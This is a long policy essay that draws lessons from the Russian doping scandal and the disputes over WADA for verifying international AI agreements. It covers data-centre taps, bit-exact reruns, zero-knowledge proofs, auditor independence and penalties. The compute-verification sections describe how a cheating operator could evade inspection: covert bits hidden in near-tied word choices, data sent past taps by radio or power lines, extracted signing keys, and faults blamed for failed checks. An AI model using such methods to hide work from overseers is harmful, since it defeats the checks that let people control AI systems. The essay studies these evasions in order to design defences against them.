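Powerful AI chips are too complicated for anyone to be sure they are free of sabotage, but Cankaya proposes a way to use them anyway. A small, simple computer gives the fast chip the question but not the answer the operator has declared, so a sabotaged chip can't just repeat that answer and has to compute its own.

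Inspectors would not have to rerun much of the work. The formula for repeated doping tests applies here. If 0.1% of requests break the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a violation, whether the data centre handles a million requests a day or a billion. Rarer violations are harder to find. If 20 requests in a million are forbidden, 3,000 checks a day have only a 6% chance of finding one on any given day, but about an 83% chance over a month.

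A secret training run might produce no answers that an inspector could check by rerunning the computation, but its results must still leave the chips to be useful. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore measures how well a permitted computation predicts the outgoing data, and treats whatever it cannot predict as capacity that could be used for smuggling. The rerun can take place on the operator's computers in an enclosure that the inspector controls, or on the inspector's computers in an enclosure that the operator controls. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data that went into it.

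### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Chips store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds this to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

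An AI model adds up long lists of numbers for every word it writes. The chip splits these sums into parts, and the split depends partly on how many requests it is handling at the time. Different splits can give slightly different totals because of rounding. Occasionally the difference changes a word, and the rest of the answer can then change too. An honest operator could therefore fail a check that required identical answers.

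Inspectors could accept small differences and judge statistically whether an answer probably came from the declared model. This is quick, but whenever two words are almost equally likely, a cheating operator could choose between them to send one bit of hidden information.

Another way is to force every chip to do its arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (2025) does this, and Cankaya reports that it got identical results from several types of Nvidia chip. *Verde* also provides a way to settle disputes when two parties run the same long computation and get different results. A referee compares their records at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where they first diverge, and so on. For a job of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step on which they disagree, and the referee reruns only that step.

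*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to predict the rounding of the operator's chips without changing them. The inspector needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number to log. A software emulator can then reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly. Cankaya, who built the emulator, has shown this for a small model, Qwen3 4B, and says he has not yet made the emulator efficient.

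### Security inside the chip or on the cable

The alternative to taps is for each chip to keep its own record of what it has loaded, signed by a protected area of the chip. An inspector could use both methods, but they fail in different ways.

| | Security features in the chip | Separate taps and reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some chips already have them, but new features have to wait for new chips | Engineers could add them to existing data centres |
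| What each side has to trust | The chip's designer and everyone in its supply chain | Its own computers, and simple optical parts that both sides can inspect |
| What they observe | The model and code the chip has loaded | Data going in and out |
| How a cheat might beat them | Extract the signing key, or use a hidden flaw | Send data past the tap, for example by radio or through the power line |
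| What the site needs | Protection against physical attacks on the chip | Guards, sensors and a sealed room |

Cankaya is pessimistic about building a chip that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

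Taps need close physical control of the building, so inspectors would have to watch who enters, what they touch, and whether the machines give off suspicious signals. The Investigative Committee controlled the Moscow laboratory, but that gave no protection because the committee belonged to the state under investigation. Both sides would have to help guard a data centre.

Even then some data could get out. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold hidden channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. Taps would therefore be much better at stopping an operator from removing a secretly trained model than at stopping the operator from secretly asking a model short questions.

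### What engineers have built so far

Network taps are ordinary technology; the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea for rival states. They have multiple processors check the same fingerprints, so the states don't need a processor that they all trust.

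Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with a statistical rerun on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm is also working on "memory wipes", in which an inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it, to show that there was no room left for anything else. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which is better than letting the builders test their own work.

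Zero-knowledge proofs work on models of moderate size but are slow. In one demonstration, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. The slowness may be less of a problem because inspectors need to check only a sample of the work. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. The most capable models are much larger, and he estimates that a model 100 times the size would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

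Nobody has shown the whole system working in a large data centre whose owner wants to defeat it. Much of the traffic leaving a data centre has nothing to do with questions and answers, and it is unclear how much of it an inspector could account for. Monitoring a big training run would be harder than monitoring Heron's answers, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Inspectors would have to tap those internal links or put the whole cluster inside one guarded perimeter. Engineers have not yet established that optical splitters work reliably on the fastest links, or worked out how to install and power the taps without giving either side a chance to tamper. Harack and colleagues would add a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run the confidential checks. That would be easier to guard than a sealed room at every site, but the operator would have to send its secrets there.

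There will also be false alarms, because memory errors and software faults can make an honest operator fail a check. Cankaya worries that a cheat could blame every failed check on a malfunction. RUSADA tried this defence, and it failed largely because nobody had mentioned any malfunction until WADA found the changes. An AI agreement could therefore require operators to report faults and repairs as they happen, before they know which records the inspector will ask for.

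## Who should run the tests, and who should pay for them?

Fingerprints and fault reports help only if the person who checks them is free to report what she finds. RUSADA and the Moscow laboratory both had evidence of doping and gave it to the sports ministry. Sport has spent more than thirty years trying to separate testers from people with a stake in the result.

### Testers with two jobs

This conflict can arise even when a government is not corrupt. iNADO's *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026) describes how the conflict weakened testing in Canada and Australia in the 1980s. The Canadian athletics federation wanted fast sprinters and was also responsible for dealing with doping. It failed to deal with Ben Johnson, who later lost his 1988 Olympic gold medal. In Australia, the institute that trained elite athletes also ran their drug tests. A Senate committee called its testing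 policy "worse than no drug program at all", because athletes on drugs could use it to claim they were clean.

Both countries then set up separate agencies, but a separate agency can still come under pressure. Australia's agency investigated two professional sports in 2013, as an election approached. A court later heard evidence that the government had tried to influence how and when the agency carried out the investigation.

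WADA depends on the bodies it supervises, which causes similar trouble. Anders Besseberg, for example, was on WADA's board while president of the international biathlon federation. An outside review found that he and his allies were "protecting Russian interests in virtually everything they did", and Norway later convicted him of corruption offences.

WADA has since tried to dilute this influence. Sports Integrity Initiative's *WADA Foundation Board unanimously approves further governance reforms* (2021) lists an independent ethics board and new executive committee seats for an athlete and an independent member. The full board grew from 38 to 42 members to make room for athletes and national agencies, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*. With only four of the 42 seats, the new members can voice their views but have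 little power over decisions.

### Rules to keep ministries out

Since 2015 the Code has required national agencies to make their own operational decisions. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is more specific:

- No government or sports body may exert undue influence on the agency's work.
- Nobody who helps run such a body may take part in the agency's operations at the same time.
- The agency may not hand any part of doping control to such a body.
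- The agency decides how to spend its budget and whom to employ.

These rules would have forbidden the messages between RUSADA and the ministry, but RUSADA was already breaking rules. The rules also let the funder, usually the government, set an agency's budget, so a ministry that can't choose which athletes to test can still keep the number of tests low.

WADA also has to find out whether agencies are following the rules. iNADO, which represents national agencies, worries that WADA's compliance checks focus on technical procedures, which an agency can carry out well without being independent. A Council of Europe team visited Russia in 2013 to check its anti-doping work, and its report mentioned none of the problems that Pound's commission found two years later. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said in December that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for the new rules (Euronews'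 *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026)).

### The allegations about RUSADA's director

Veronika Loginova has led RUSADA since December 2021. RUSADA's *Loginova Veronika Viktorovna* says she previously worked on anti-doping support for national teams at a federal medical agency. According to The Insider, she then ran the sports ministry's anti-doping department. The new Code bars anyone from working for a ministry and an anti-doping agency at the same time, but it doesn't stop them from moving from one to the other.

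In April 2026 The Insider alleged that Loginova's long-term partner, Dmitry Kovalev, is an FSB colonel. Kovalev had appeared as an expert witness for RUSADA in the CAS case about the Moscow data. The Insider cites leaked flight bookings that list the couple together as evidence of their relationship. It also alleged that the FSB had moved Russia's doping programme into a defence research centre called Signal, under the official who oversees its work on poisons. These claims about Signal are harder for outsiders to check because they rest on phone records, a document and unnamed sources.

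Loginova had already denied a separate February report in the *New York Times* that she may have helped hide test results at Sochi. She called it "fantasies" and said she had run an education programme there and had no contact with the laboratory. Her denial does not address the later claim about her partner. In May she said nobody had formally accused RUSADA of anything and its system was "above board" (TASS's *No formal accusations levied against Russian anti-doping body*).

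WADA referred The Insider's allegations to its investigations department. The Insider's *WADA opens investigation into RUSADA chief Veronika Loginova* reports that the department had been examining another serious allegation about the same person since December 2025. WADA's managers said they knew little about that inquiry because the department is independent of them. This is an improvement on 2012, when WADA's staff forwarded Pishchalnikova's email to athletics officials.

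The investigators may find it hard to inspect RUSADA in person. In September, Loginova said that WADA's experts were unwilling to come to Russia for an on-site audit because of safety concerns (Lenta.ru, *WADA побоялось проводить очный аудит РУСАДА в России*, 2026). If the allegation about her partner is true, it also exposes a gap in the independence rules, which deal mainly with who holds which post. Kovalev would not need a post at RUSADA to influence the agency.

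### Bringing in outside testers

The International Testing Agency (ITA) grew out of a 2015 Olympic summit that called for testing to be independent of sports organisations. The ITA says that in 2026 it did the daily anti-doping work of 89 international federations and ran programmes at more than 1,000 events. It also oversees testing of the Russian athletes returning to international competition.

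The International Testing Agency's (ITA) record in weightlifting shows what an outside body can do. McLaren's 2020 investigation found that the sport's federation had covered up 40 positive tests and could not account for more than $10 million. The ITA took over unprocessed cases, and some ended in lifetime bans.

But federations don't have to use the ITA. Some give it all their anti-doping work, others give it only part, and athletics and biathlon have set up their own separate integrity units. The IOC has a representative on the ITA's board, and Gupta mentions that the board's chairman, Jacques Antenen, is a former auditor of WADA. In minutes from June 2025, the ITA (2026) reported progress towards "sustainable financial independence", which suggests that it was not yet financially independent. The ITA is therefore more independent of any one federation than of organised sport as a whole.

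Foreign testers have also worked inside Russia. After RUSADA lost the right to test in November 2015, UK Anti-Doping took over much of the planning. WADA reported in June 2016 that 736 planned tests had not been carried out over about three and a half months, for various reasons, and that armed FSB officers had threatened testers who tried to reach athletes in closed cities. UK Anti-Doping could choose whom to test without asking the ministry, but it still needed the Russian state to let testers reach the athletes.

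WADA's double-blind trial samples can expose a dishonest laboratory. In an ordinary blind trial, the chemists know they have a trial sample but not what it contains. This checks their skill, which wasn't the problem in Moscow. In a double-blind trial, the sample looks like an athlete's, so a laboratory that hides positives might hide this one too and be caught.

Even a double-blind sample might not have exposed the scheme in Moscow, because the ministry decided case by case whom to protect. A trial sample with a foreigner's details would probably have gone to "quarantine", and the laboratory would have reported it correctly. WADA needed a sample that seemed to come from a promising Russian athlete, with paperwork that would convince RUSADA, which looked up the names. An AI inspectorate could similarly give evaluators a model with a hidden ability that the inspectorate already knew about.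 The trial would test the evaluators' honesty only if they believed the model belonged to a company their government wanted to protect.

### Should the host country test at its own Games?

In June 2026 a WADA working group proposed that host countries' agencies no longer plan tests, select athletes or manage results at major events. Bańka said this would protect events from allegations of bias, "whether justified or not" (Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026)). The July draft still covered world championships in Olympic sports, according to Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026).

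The version that WADA's executive committee approved in September is narrower. According to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026), another report by the Chinese state agency, it applies to the Olympics and Paralympics, and federations can choose whether to apply it to their own events. Testers from the host country also may not take samples from their compatriots unless there is no practical alternative. WADA's director general acknowledged concerns about cost and logistics.

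The United States, which will host the 2028 Olympics, objected. Sara Carter, the White House drug policy director, argued that federations and the private companies they hire have even stronger conflicts of interest. Travis Tygart of USADA said the plan would "hand control back to sport" (Sport Resolutions (2026)). Both have an interest in USADA's role in Los Angeles, but their objection is good. Removing the national agency deals with national bias but gives more work to testers that sports bodies choose and pay. The new rules also concern planning and collection, whereas the swap at Sochi took place in the laboratory and could have happened even if honest testers had collected every sample.

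### When a government stops paying

By November 2026 the United States owed WADA $11.4 million, its full dues for three years. According to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026), the Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so WADA could lose a second dollar for each one that Washington withholds. The unpaid American dues for 2026 were about $4 million, and losing the matching money too would bring the loss to roughly 15% of that year's budget. WADA has already cut research funding and left posts vacant.

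Russia hasn't paid either. It says it sent its 2023 contribution of about $1.27 million in December 2024, and it believes a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the money because of sanctions.

The American refusal to pay is deliberate. Gupta, who decided in 2024 to withhold the dues, wanted WADA to carry out reforms after the Chinese swimmers case and accept an independent audit of its compliance work. He also wanted it to drop litigation affecting USADA, suspend plans to penalise governments that withhold dues, and ensure that the United States kept its seat on the executive committee. WADA refused to tie dues to reforms. The United States then lost the seat. Xinhua reported that this happened automatically under WADA's rules, while Gupta called it a "power-driven maneuver".

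He argues that WADA should not receive public money without answering for decisions like its silence over the swimmers. The demand for an audit fits that argument well, since an audit could embarrass any country, including the United States. The demands about litigation and the seat, however, would have protected the payer and its own national agency from the body that supervises them. If every large contributor made such demands, WADA would have trouble disciplining any of them.

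The IOC can also put pressure on American bodies. Gupta says its contract for the 2034 Winter Games in Salt Lake City allows it to take the Games away if they don't respect WADA's "supreme authority". Withholding dues has done little so far to discipline WADA. In June 2026 Carter was still asking for the audit, and WADA approved the host-country rules over her objections.

An AI inspectorate would have fewer and richer members, so a single member could do more damage by refusing to pay. Members could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance and by not making one member's contribution depend on another's. They could still demand an audit of the inspectorate, but through a vote and under terms that apply to everyone.

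### Who tests AI developers now?

An AI developer's own staff can test a model earliest and know it best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors with access to confidential information. Many in Brundage's group work for organisations that do such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they are frank about its weaknesses. In January 2026 they wrote that developers took part voluntarily and negotiated the terms case by case. An evaluator who wanted access to the next model had a reason to soften her criticism of the current one.

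Two companies have since given evaluators a stronger position. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The company compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. But Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

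In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could benefit a developer if it meant that a critical report came out a month after the model. Agreements should therefore set a maximum delay and let assessors disclose during it that a report exists.

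Under the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

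National institutes don't need money from developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has 21–50 people and Apollo has 15–20. But most institutes publish little about their tests, and they answer to governments that may want their own companies to win. The international network of institutes began in 2024 with ten governments and blocs as members, not including China. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.

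| Tester | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who can hold back a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | For most such evaluators, donors and developers | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and each assessor | For most such evaluators, donors and developers | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact secrets and request delays |
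| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company | Depends on the contract |
| National institute | Its government | Taxpayers | Usually the developer, voluntarily | Its government |
| International body (none exists) | The treaty's members | The members | The developer and its government | Depends on the treaty |

Access is the weakest part of today's arrangements. An honest, well-paid auditor can still find nothing if the developer has not shown her the right model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. The EU's AI Act goes further by giving the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models.

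Changing who pays would also help. Financial auditors try not to depend on one client for more than 10–15% of their fees, but there are so few leading AI developers that their auditors would find this difficult. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't choose between them because there is little evidence on how well each works. Insurers have reason to want accurate reports about losses they would have to cover, but those losses probably would not include the consequences of breaking a treaty. For an agreement between states, a levy on declared compute, paid into a fund that hires the auditors, seems more suitable. The developer would pay the same whatever the auditor found, and would have no say in whom the fund hired next.

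### Drawing the auditor by lot

Sport already chooses some athletes for testing at random, and an AI agreement could choose its testers at random too. Suppose ten firms are qualified and three of them are lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire a lenient one every year. A random draw would give it a lenient one 30% of the time, and three years in a row less than 3% of the time. Firms would also have less to gain from being lenient, because leniency would not win them the next contract.

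Vetoes would quickly undo this. The inspected party will want to reject some firms, perhaps because it fears spies. If it knows which firms are strict and can reject four of them, three of the remaining six are lenient, and its chance of getting a lenient one rises to 50%. If it can reject seven, only lenient firms remain, and it is in effect choosing its own auditor again.

The draw also needs enough candidates. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety tests of the most advanced models, and the organisations specialise. For example, Apollo mainly looks for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A draw among biological specialists might have only one or two candidates. Drawing the lead auditor at random and letting that firm hire specialists would partly solve this.

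Choosing the testing firm by lot would do little if the inspected state controls every firm in the pool. If all the firms are Chinese and fear Beijing, or all are American and need US government contracts, it hardly matters which one is chosen. The pool has to include firms from several countries, and the inspected state has to admit whichever one is chosen.

### Letting rivals test each other

The United States and China could instead each test the other's models, alongside the developer's national institute. A rival has the strongest motive to find a violation, and Beijing can't order an American tester to enter a false result. The closest parallel in sport is sending samples to foreign laboratories for analysis, as CHINADA has done with some of its own.

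But a rival also has a motive to invent violations. The quarrel between USADA and CHINADA shows how differently two national agencies can interpret the same test results. A pass from a rival would be more convincing than a fail, because Chinese testers who reported that an American model lacked a forbidden ability would be giving up a chance to accuse the United States. If they reported that it had the ability, others would want the test repeated, and a third party could do that by running the same test on the sealed copy of the model.

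A rival won't always be honest when it passes a model, though. An intelligence service that found a dangerous weakness in the other side's model might say nothing and exploit it later. The two governments might also go easy on each other if both wanted to break the limit. A third tester, from a country with no leading developer, would guard against both problems if it could find staff with enough expertise.

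Access would be the hardest thing to negotiate. China restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and American export controls can stop foreigners from seeing certain information. Each side would also be reluctant to reveal its tests, because the other could train a model to pass them. The sealed room that Cankaya proposes for checking data centres could be adapted for testing models. Each side would bring its own tests on its own computers, and only an agreed result would leave the room. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as a fail and how long the third party has to settle a disagreement, during which the model would stay out of use.

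## What had to be proved, and what penalties followed?

Two governments have to settle who must prove a failed test, and to what standard, before they can agree on what counts as one. In the Russian cases, CAS arbitrators applied different rules to the athletes and to RUSADA, the national anti-doping agency. They would not punish an athlete for the Sochi sample swaps without evidence about that athlete, and most of the accused athletes won. But they held RUSADA liable for tampering that nobody had shown it took part in.

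### Why most of the Sochi athletes won

In late 2017 the IOC stripped 43 Russians of their Sochi results and banned them from the Olympics for life. CAS decided 39 of their appeals on 1 February 2018, eight days before the next Winter Games opened in Pyeongchang. Twenty-eight athletes won outright and got their results back. In the other 11 cases the arbitrators found a violation but reduced the life ban to exclusion from Pyeongchang.

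The arbitrators had to be "comfortably satisfied" of each athlete's guilt, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". CAS said its task was to judge 39 individuals and that it had not been asked whether Russia ran a scheme at Sochi.

The skier Alexander Legkov, who had won gold over 50 kilometres, was among the 28. He was on the list of athletes whose samples the Russians planned to swap, and his bottles had suspicious scratches. But the list showed only what officials intended, the scratches meant at most that someone had opened the bottles, and Rodchenkov had not seen Legkov take the steroid cocktail or hand over clean urine. The bobsleigh pilot Alexander Zubkov lost his case because his urine contained more salt than a healthy body could produce. The urine was his own, so he must have supplied it in advance.

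The swap had also removed the evidence that makes most doping cases easy to prove. The Sochi bottles held clean urine, so the IOC had to prove what each athlete had done in Russia months earlier.

Inferring guilt from the list would have been unfair to any athlete on it who did not know about the plan. Suppose 33 of the 37 athletes on the list took part knowingly. A tribunal that could not tell which ones they were and convicted all 37 would be right in 89% of cases, but it would punish four innocent people.

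CAS's secretary general stressed that the rulings did not declare the 28 athletes innocent. The IOC then declined to invite those who still wanted to compete in Pyeongchang. A group of excluded Russians went back to CAS and lost on the day of the opening ceremony, because the arbitrators considered the refusal to invite them an eligibility decision rather than a punishment.

### Four rowers wait twelve years

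The Moscow laboratory's database later linked specific drugs to specific people's samples, which the evidence in the Sochi cases had not done. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* describes a case that depended on the database. Vladislav Ryabtsev, Denis Kleshnev, Vyacheslav Mikhaylevskiy and Sergej Fedorovtsev gave samples in June and July 2014 that contained trenbolone, methenolone and oxandrolone, the three steroids in Rodchenkov's cocktail.

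The agency notified the four rowers on 13 April 2021, and the CAS division that hears first-instance doping cases found against them on 13 April 2026, almost twelve years after the first samples. The public announcement came in November. Three of the rowers received bans of two years and three months, counted from the day of notification, so the bans had ended in July 2023, 33 months before the decision. Fedorovtsev received no ban. All four lost their results from the summer of 2014 to the end of 2015.

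Russia is to blame for much of the delay because it kept the database from WADA until 2019 and then handed over an altered version. It is harder to blame Russia for the five years between notification and decision, which the International Testing Agency attributes only to "prolonged and complex proceedings". The rowers can still appeal, and those who finished behind them in 2014 have waited most of a sporting career for a corrected result.

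### RUSADA answers for what others did

WADA had less to prove in its 2020 case against RUSADA. It had to show that tampering with the Moscow data was more likely than not, but it did not have to name the people responsible. The panel said the evidence would also have met the stricter standard of proof in Swiss law.

RUSADA argued that it could not be liable for acts by unknown people in a laboratory it did not control. The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected this because liability under the compliance rules depends only on whether the signatory met its obligation. RUSADA had promised that WADA would receive authentic data, and WADA had not received it. The panel thought the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could avoid liability by blaming its government, since any government willing to interfere could then do it without penalty.

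The rule is hard on RUSADA's staff, who may have known as little about the tampering as WADA did. But WADA had a contract with RUSADA, and Russia needed RUSADA to be in good standing. WADA had no contract with the Investigative Committee and could not bring it before CAS.

RUSADA also said it had never agreed to the compliance rules, which took effect in April 2018, and had been too busy to take part in the consultation on them. The panel ruled that RUSADA had accepted the rules by its conduct, and found no evidence that it had been too busy to take part.

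The date of the rules mattered more to WADA. WADA explains that it could not apply them to earlier conduct, so it had to leave the sample swaps at Sochi and the years of hidden positive tests out of its case. It won a penalty for the destruction of evidence about the fraud, but had no proper legal basis to seek one for the fraud itself. An AI agreement should therefore include its penalties from the first day, because adding them after someone has cheated will be difficult.

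### Why four years became two

WADA wanted penalties lasting four years. Russia could not have hosted or bid for major events, its officials could not have attended them, and its athletes could have competed only as neutrals, after showing that the tampering did not implicate them. WADA also asked for a fine of $100,000 or 10% of RUSADA's 2019 income, whichever was lower.

The panel agreed with WADA about nearly everything except the size of the penalty. It said the breach "could hardly be more serious" and that robust action was necessary to deter another. But it cut the consequences to two years and limited them to the Olympics, the Paralympics and world championships, which excluded the Youth Olympics and regional games. Russian athletes could wear national colours and make limited use of the name "Russia".

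The panel applied a test of proportionality, under which a measure must be able to achieve its aim and be necessary for it, and the aim must justify the burden on the people affected. Many of those people had nothing to do with the scheme. An 18-year-old who competed in Tokyo in 2021 was about 11 during the Sochi Games. The panel mentioned the need to change the culture of Russian sport and to encourage its next generation to compete clean. A longer exclusion might have made both harder.

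WADA replied that its original proposal had been proportionate and that the panel had not fully explained why it wanted a lighter penalty. Travis Tygart of USADA complained that Russia had again escaped a real ban. WADA's objection is a good one, because the panel accepted that the Russian authorities needed deterring but did not explain why the lighter penalty would be enough. The reduction mattered less than it might have because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Games to 2021. The two years therefore covered both Tokyo and the 2022 Winter Games in Beijing, while four years would also have covered the Paris Games.

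The Russian athletes made the opposite complaint, calling the consequences collective punishment. The panel answered that these were consequences for RUSADA and not sanctions against athletes, because nobody had accused the athletes of breaking a rule. CAS had drawn the same distinction over the Pyeongchang invitations. The distinction makes legal sense, but an athlete who competes without her flag still loses something because of what officials did.

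### Eleven years of penalties

The table leaves out exclusions over the war in Ukraine.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant and suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation, which it later revoked |
| Summer 2016 | The International Paralympic Committee excluded the whole Russian team from its Rio Games; the IOC left most decisions to each sport's federation |
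| December 2017 | The IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee and required it to pay $15 million; selected Russians competed in Pyeongchang without their flag |
| February 2018 | The IOC lifted that suspension three days after the Games |
| September 2018 | WADA reinstated RUSADA, on condition that it received the Moscow data |
| December 2019 | WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant again and proposed four years of consequences |
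| December 2020 | CAS imposed two years |
| December 2022 | The two years ended, but RUSADA did not regain its status |
| September 2023 | WADA kept RUSADA non-compliant because Russian law conflicted with the Code; RUSADA disputed this and the case went to CAS |
| June 2026 | Russia changed the law |

Athletics was stricter than most sports. Its international federation suspended the Russian federation in 2015 and did not lift the doping suspension until March 2023. In 2020 it also fined the Russians $10 million, half of it suspended, after Russian officials helped a high jumper explain missed tests with forged documents. The Russians missed the first deadline and paid in August, when they faced expulsion.

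The remaining dispute about RUSADA's status began with a remote audit in September 2022. The auditors' only critical finding was that Russia had to amend its federal law on sport, which took almost four years. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, the amended law recognises RUSADA as part of the country's sports system and requires anti-doping work to follow the Code. The law took effect on 24 June 2026.

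Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, then announced that WADA had formally told his ministry that the case at CAS would end once the two sides had settled the costs (RIA Novosti Sport's *Разбирательство WADA и РУСАДА в CAS завершено* (2026)). *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью* (Balakirev, 2026) quotes him in August calling this a settlement and saying that RUSADA could regain its status in the autumn. This is the minister's account, and he was too optimistic about the date.

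RUSADA still has to pass the on-site audit, which WADA has said it will carry out when the security situation allows. According to the Pskov news agency PAI, Veronika Loginova, the head of RUSADA, said in September that it was ready for the audit at any time and had dealt with every other finding. In late November WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that trust in RUSADA remained "very low", according to Lenta.ru. He wanted the International Testing Agency to test Russians as often as possible.

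The audit shows a problem with making reinstatement depend on a visit. If RUSADA regained its status because no auditors came, a government could benefit from making visits look dangerous. But if a visit is always required, WADA can block reinstatement indefinitely by not sending auditors. An AI agreement could avoid this by naming in advance a third country whose inspectors both sides accept and setting a deadline for sending them.

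### Exclusions over the war in Ukraine

Russian athletes have also faced restrictions unrelated to doping. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the IOC recommended that international federations exclude Russian and Belarusian athletes. From March 2023 it accepted some as individual neutrals. That October it suspended the Russian Olympic Committee for taking in sports organisations from Ukrainian territory.

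The IOC provisionally lifted the suspension on 7 July 2026, because those organisations were no longer members. Prokerala's *IOC provisionally lifts suspension of Russian Olympic Committee* (2026) reports that returning athletes must belong to an anti-doping programme that Russia has delegated to the International Testing Agency. The IOC has not yet decided whether Russian athletes may use their flag at the 2028 Olympics. The Paralympic movement had voted to end its ban earlier, in September 2025, according to Garvey's *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC’s Provisional Ban Lift?* (2026). In October 2026 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2026) ordered the international ice hockey federation to readmit Russian teams, because the federation had too little evidence for its security concerns.

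Russians are returning to competition while RUSADA is still waiting for its audit. WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, promised to be vigilant before the Los Angeles Games (ta3's *Rusi sa môžu vrátiť na olympiádu, WADA však zostáva v strehu* (2026)). The delegated programme is a reasonable compromise because it lets athletes compete without anyone having to trust RUSADA, but it also gives Russia less reason to repair RUSADA.

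### Did the penalties deter anyone?

The tampering of December 2018 and January 2019 is the best evidence that the penalties did not deter cheating. By then Russia had been under sanctions for three years. WADA had warned that failing to deliver authentic data would count as the most serious kind of non-compliance, and someone altered the data anyway.

Altering the data may have been rational. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest data would have meant a loss of 60 units for Russia in medals and embarrassment, and that the penalty for non-compliance was 100. Suppose altered data had a one in two chance of being caught and would otherwise have hidden everything. Russia's expected loss would then have been 50 if it altered the data and 60 if it was honest. This shows why the penalty for faking evidence has to be heavier than the penalty for refusing to provide it.

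| Choice | Average cost if faking and refusing carry the same penalty | Average cost if faking carries double |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over honest data | 60 | 60 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Hand over altered data | 50 | 100 |

If the penalties are equal, a violator always does better by faking evidence than by refusing to hand it over, as long as there is some chance of escaping detection. WADA's rules put both in the same category of breach. The panel could consider the degree of fault, and it called the planted messages especially egregious, but it still halved the penalty WADA had wanted.

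The penalties probably had some effect on conduct that outsiders could check. The athletics federation paid its fine, and parliament eventually changed the law. A ministry can do such things without admitting anything, and WADA can confirm them from a bank transfer or a published text. It is much harder to tell whether officials have stopped interfering with tests, and the recent allegations about RUSADA's director leave that question unresolved.

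The penalties also did only modest harm to Russian sport for most of the period. Russian athletes won 71 medals in Tokyo under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee. From February 2022, the exclusions over the war were much broader than those over doping, so nobody can separate the effect of the last ten months of the CAS penalty from the effect of the war. There is also no way to count the governments that considered a doping programme and decided against it.

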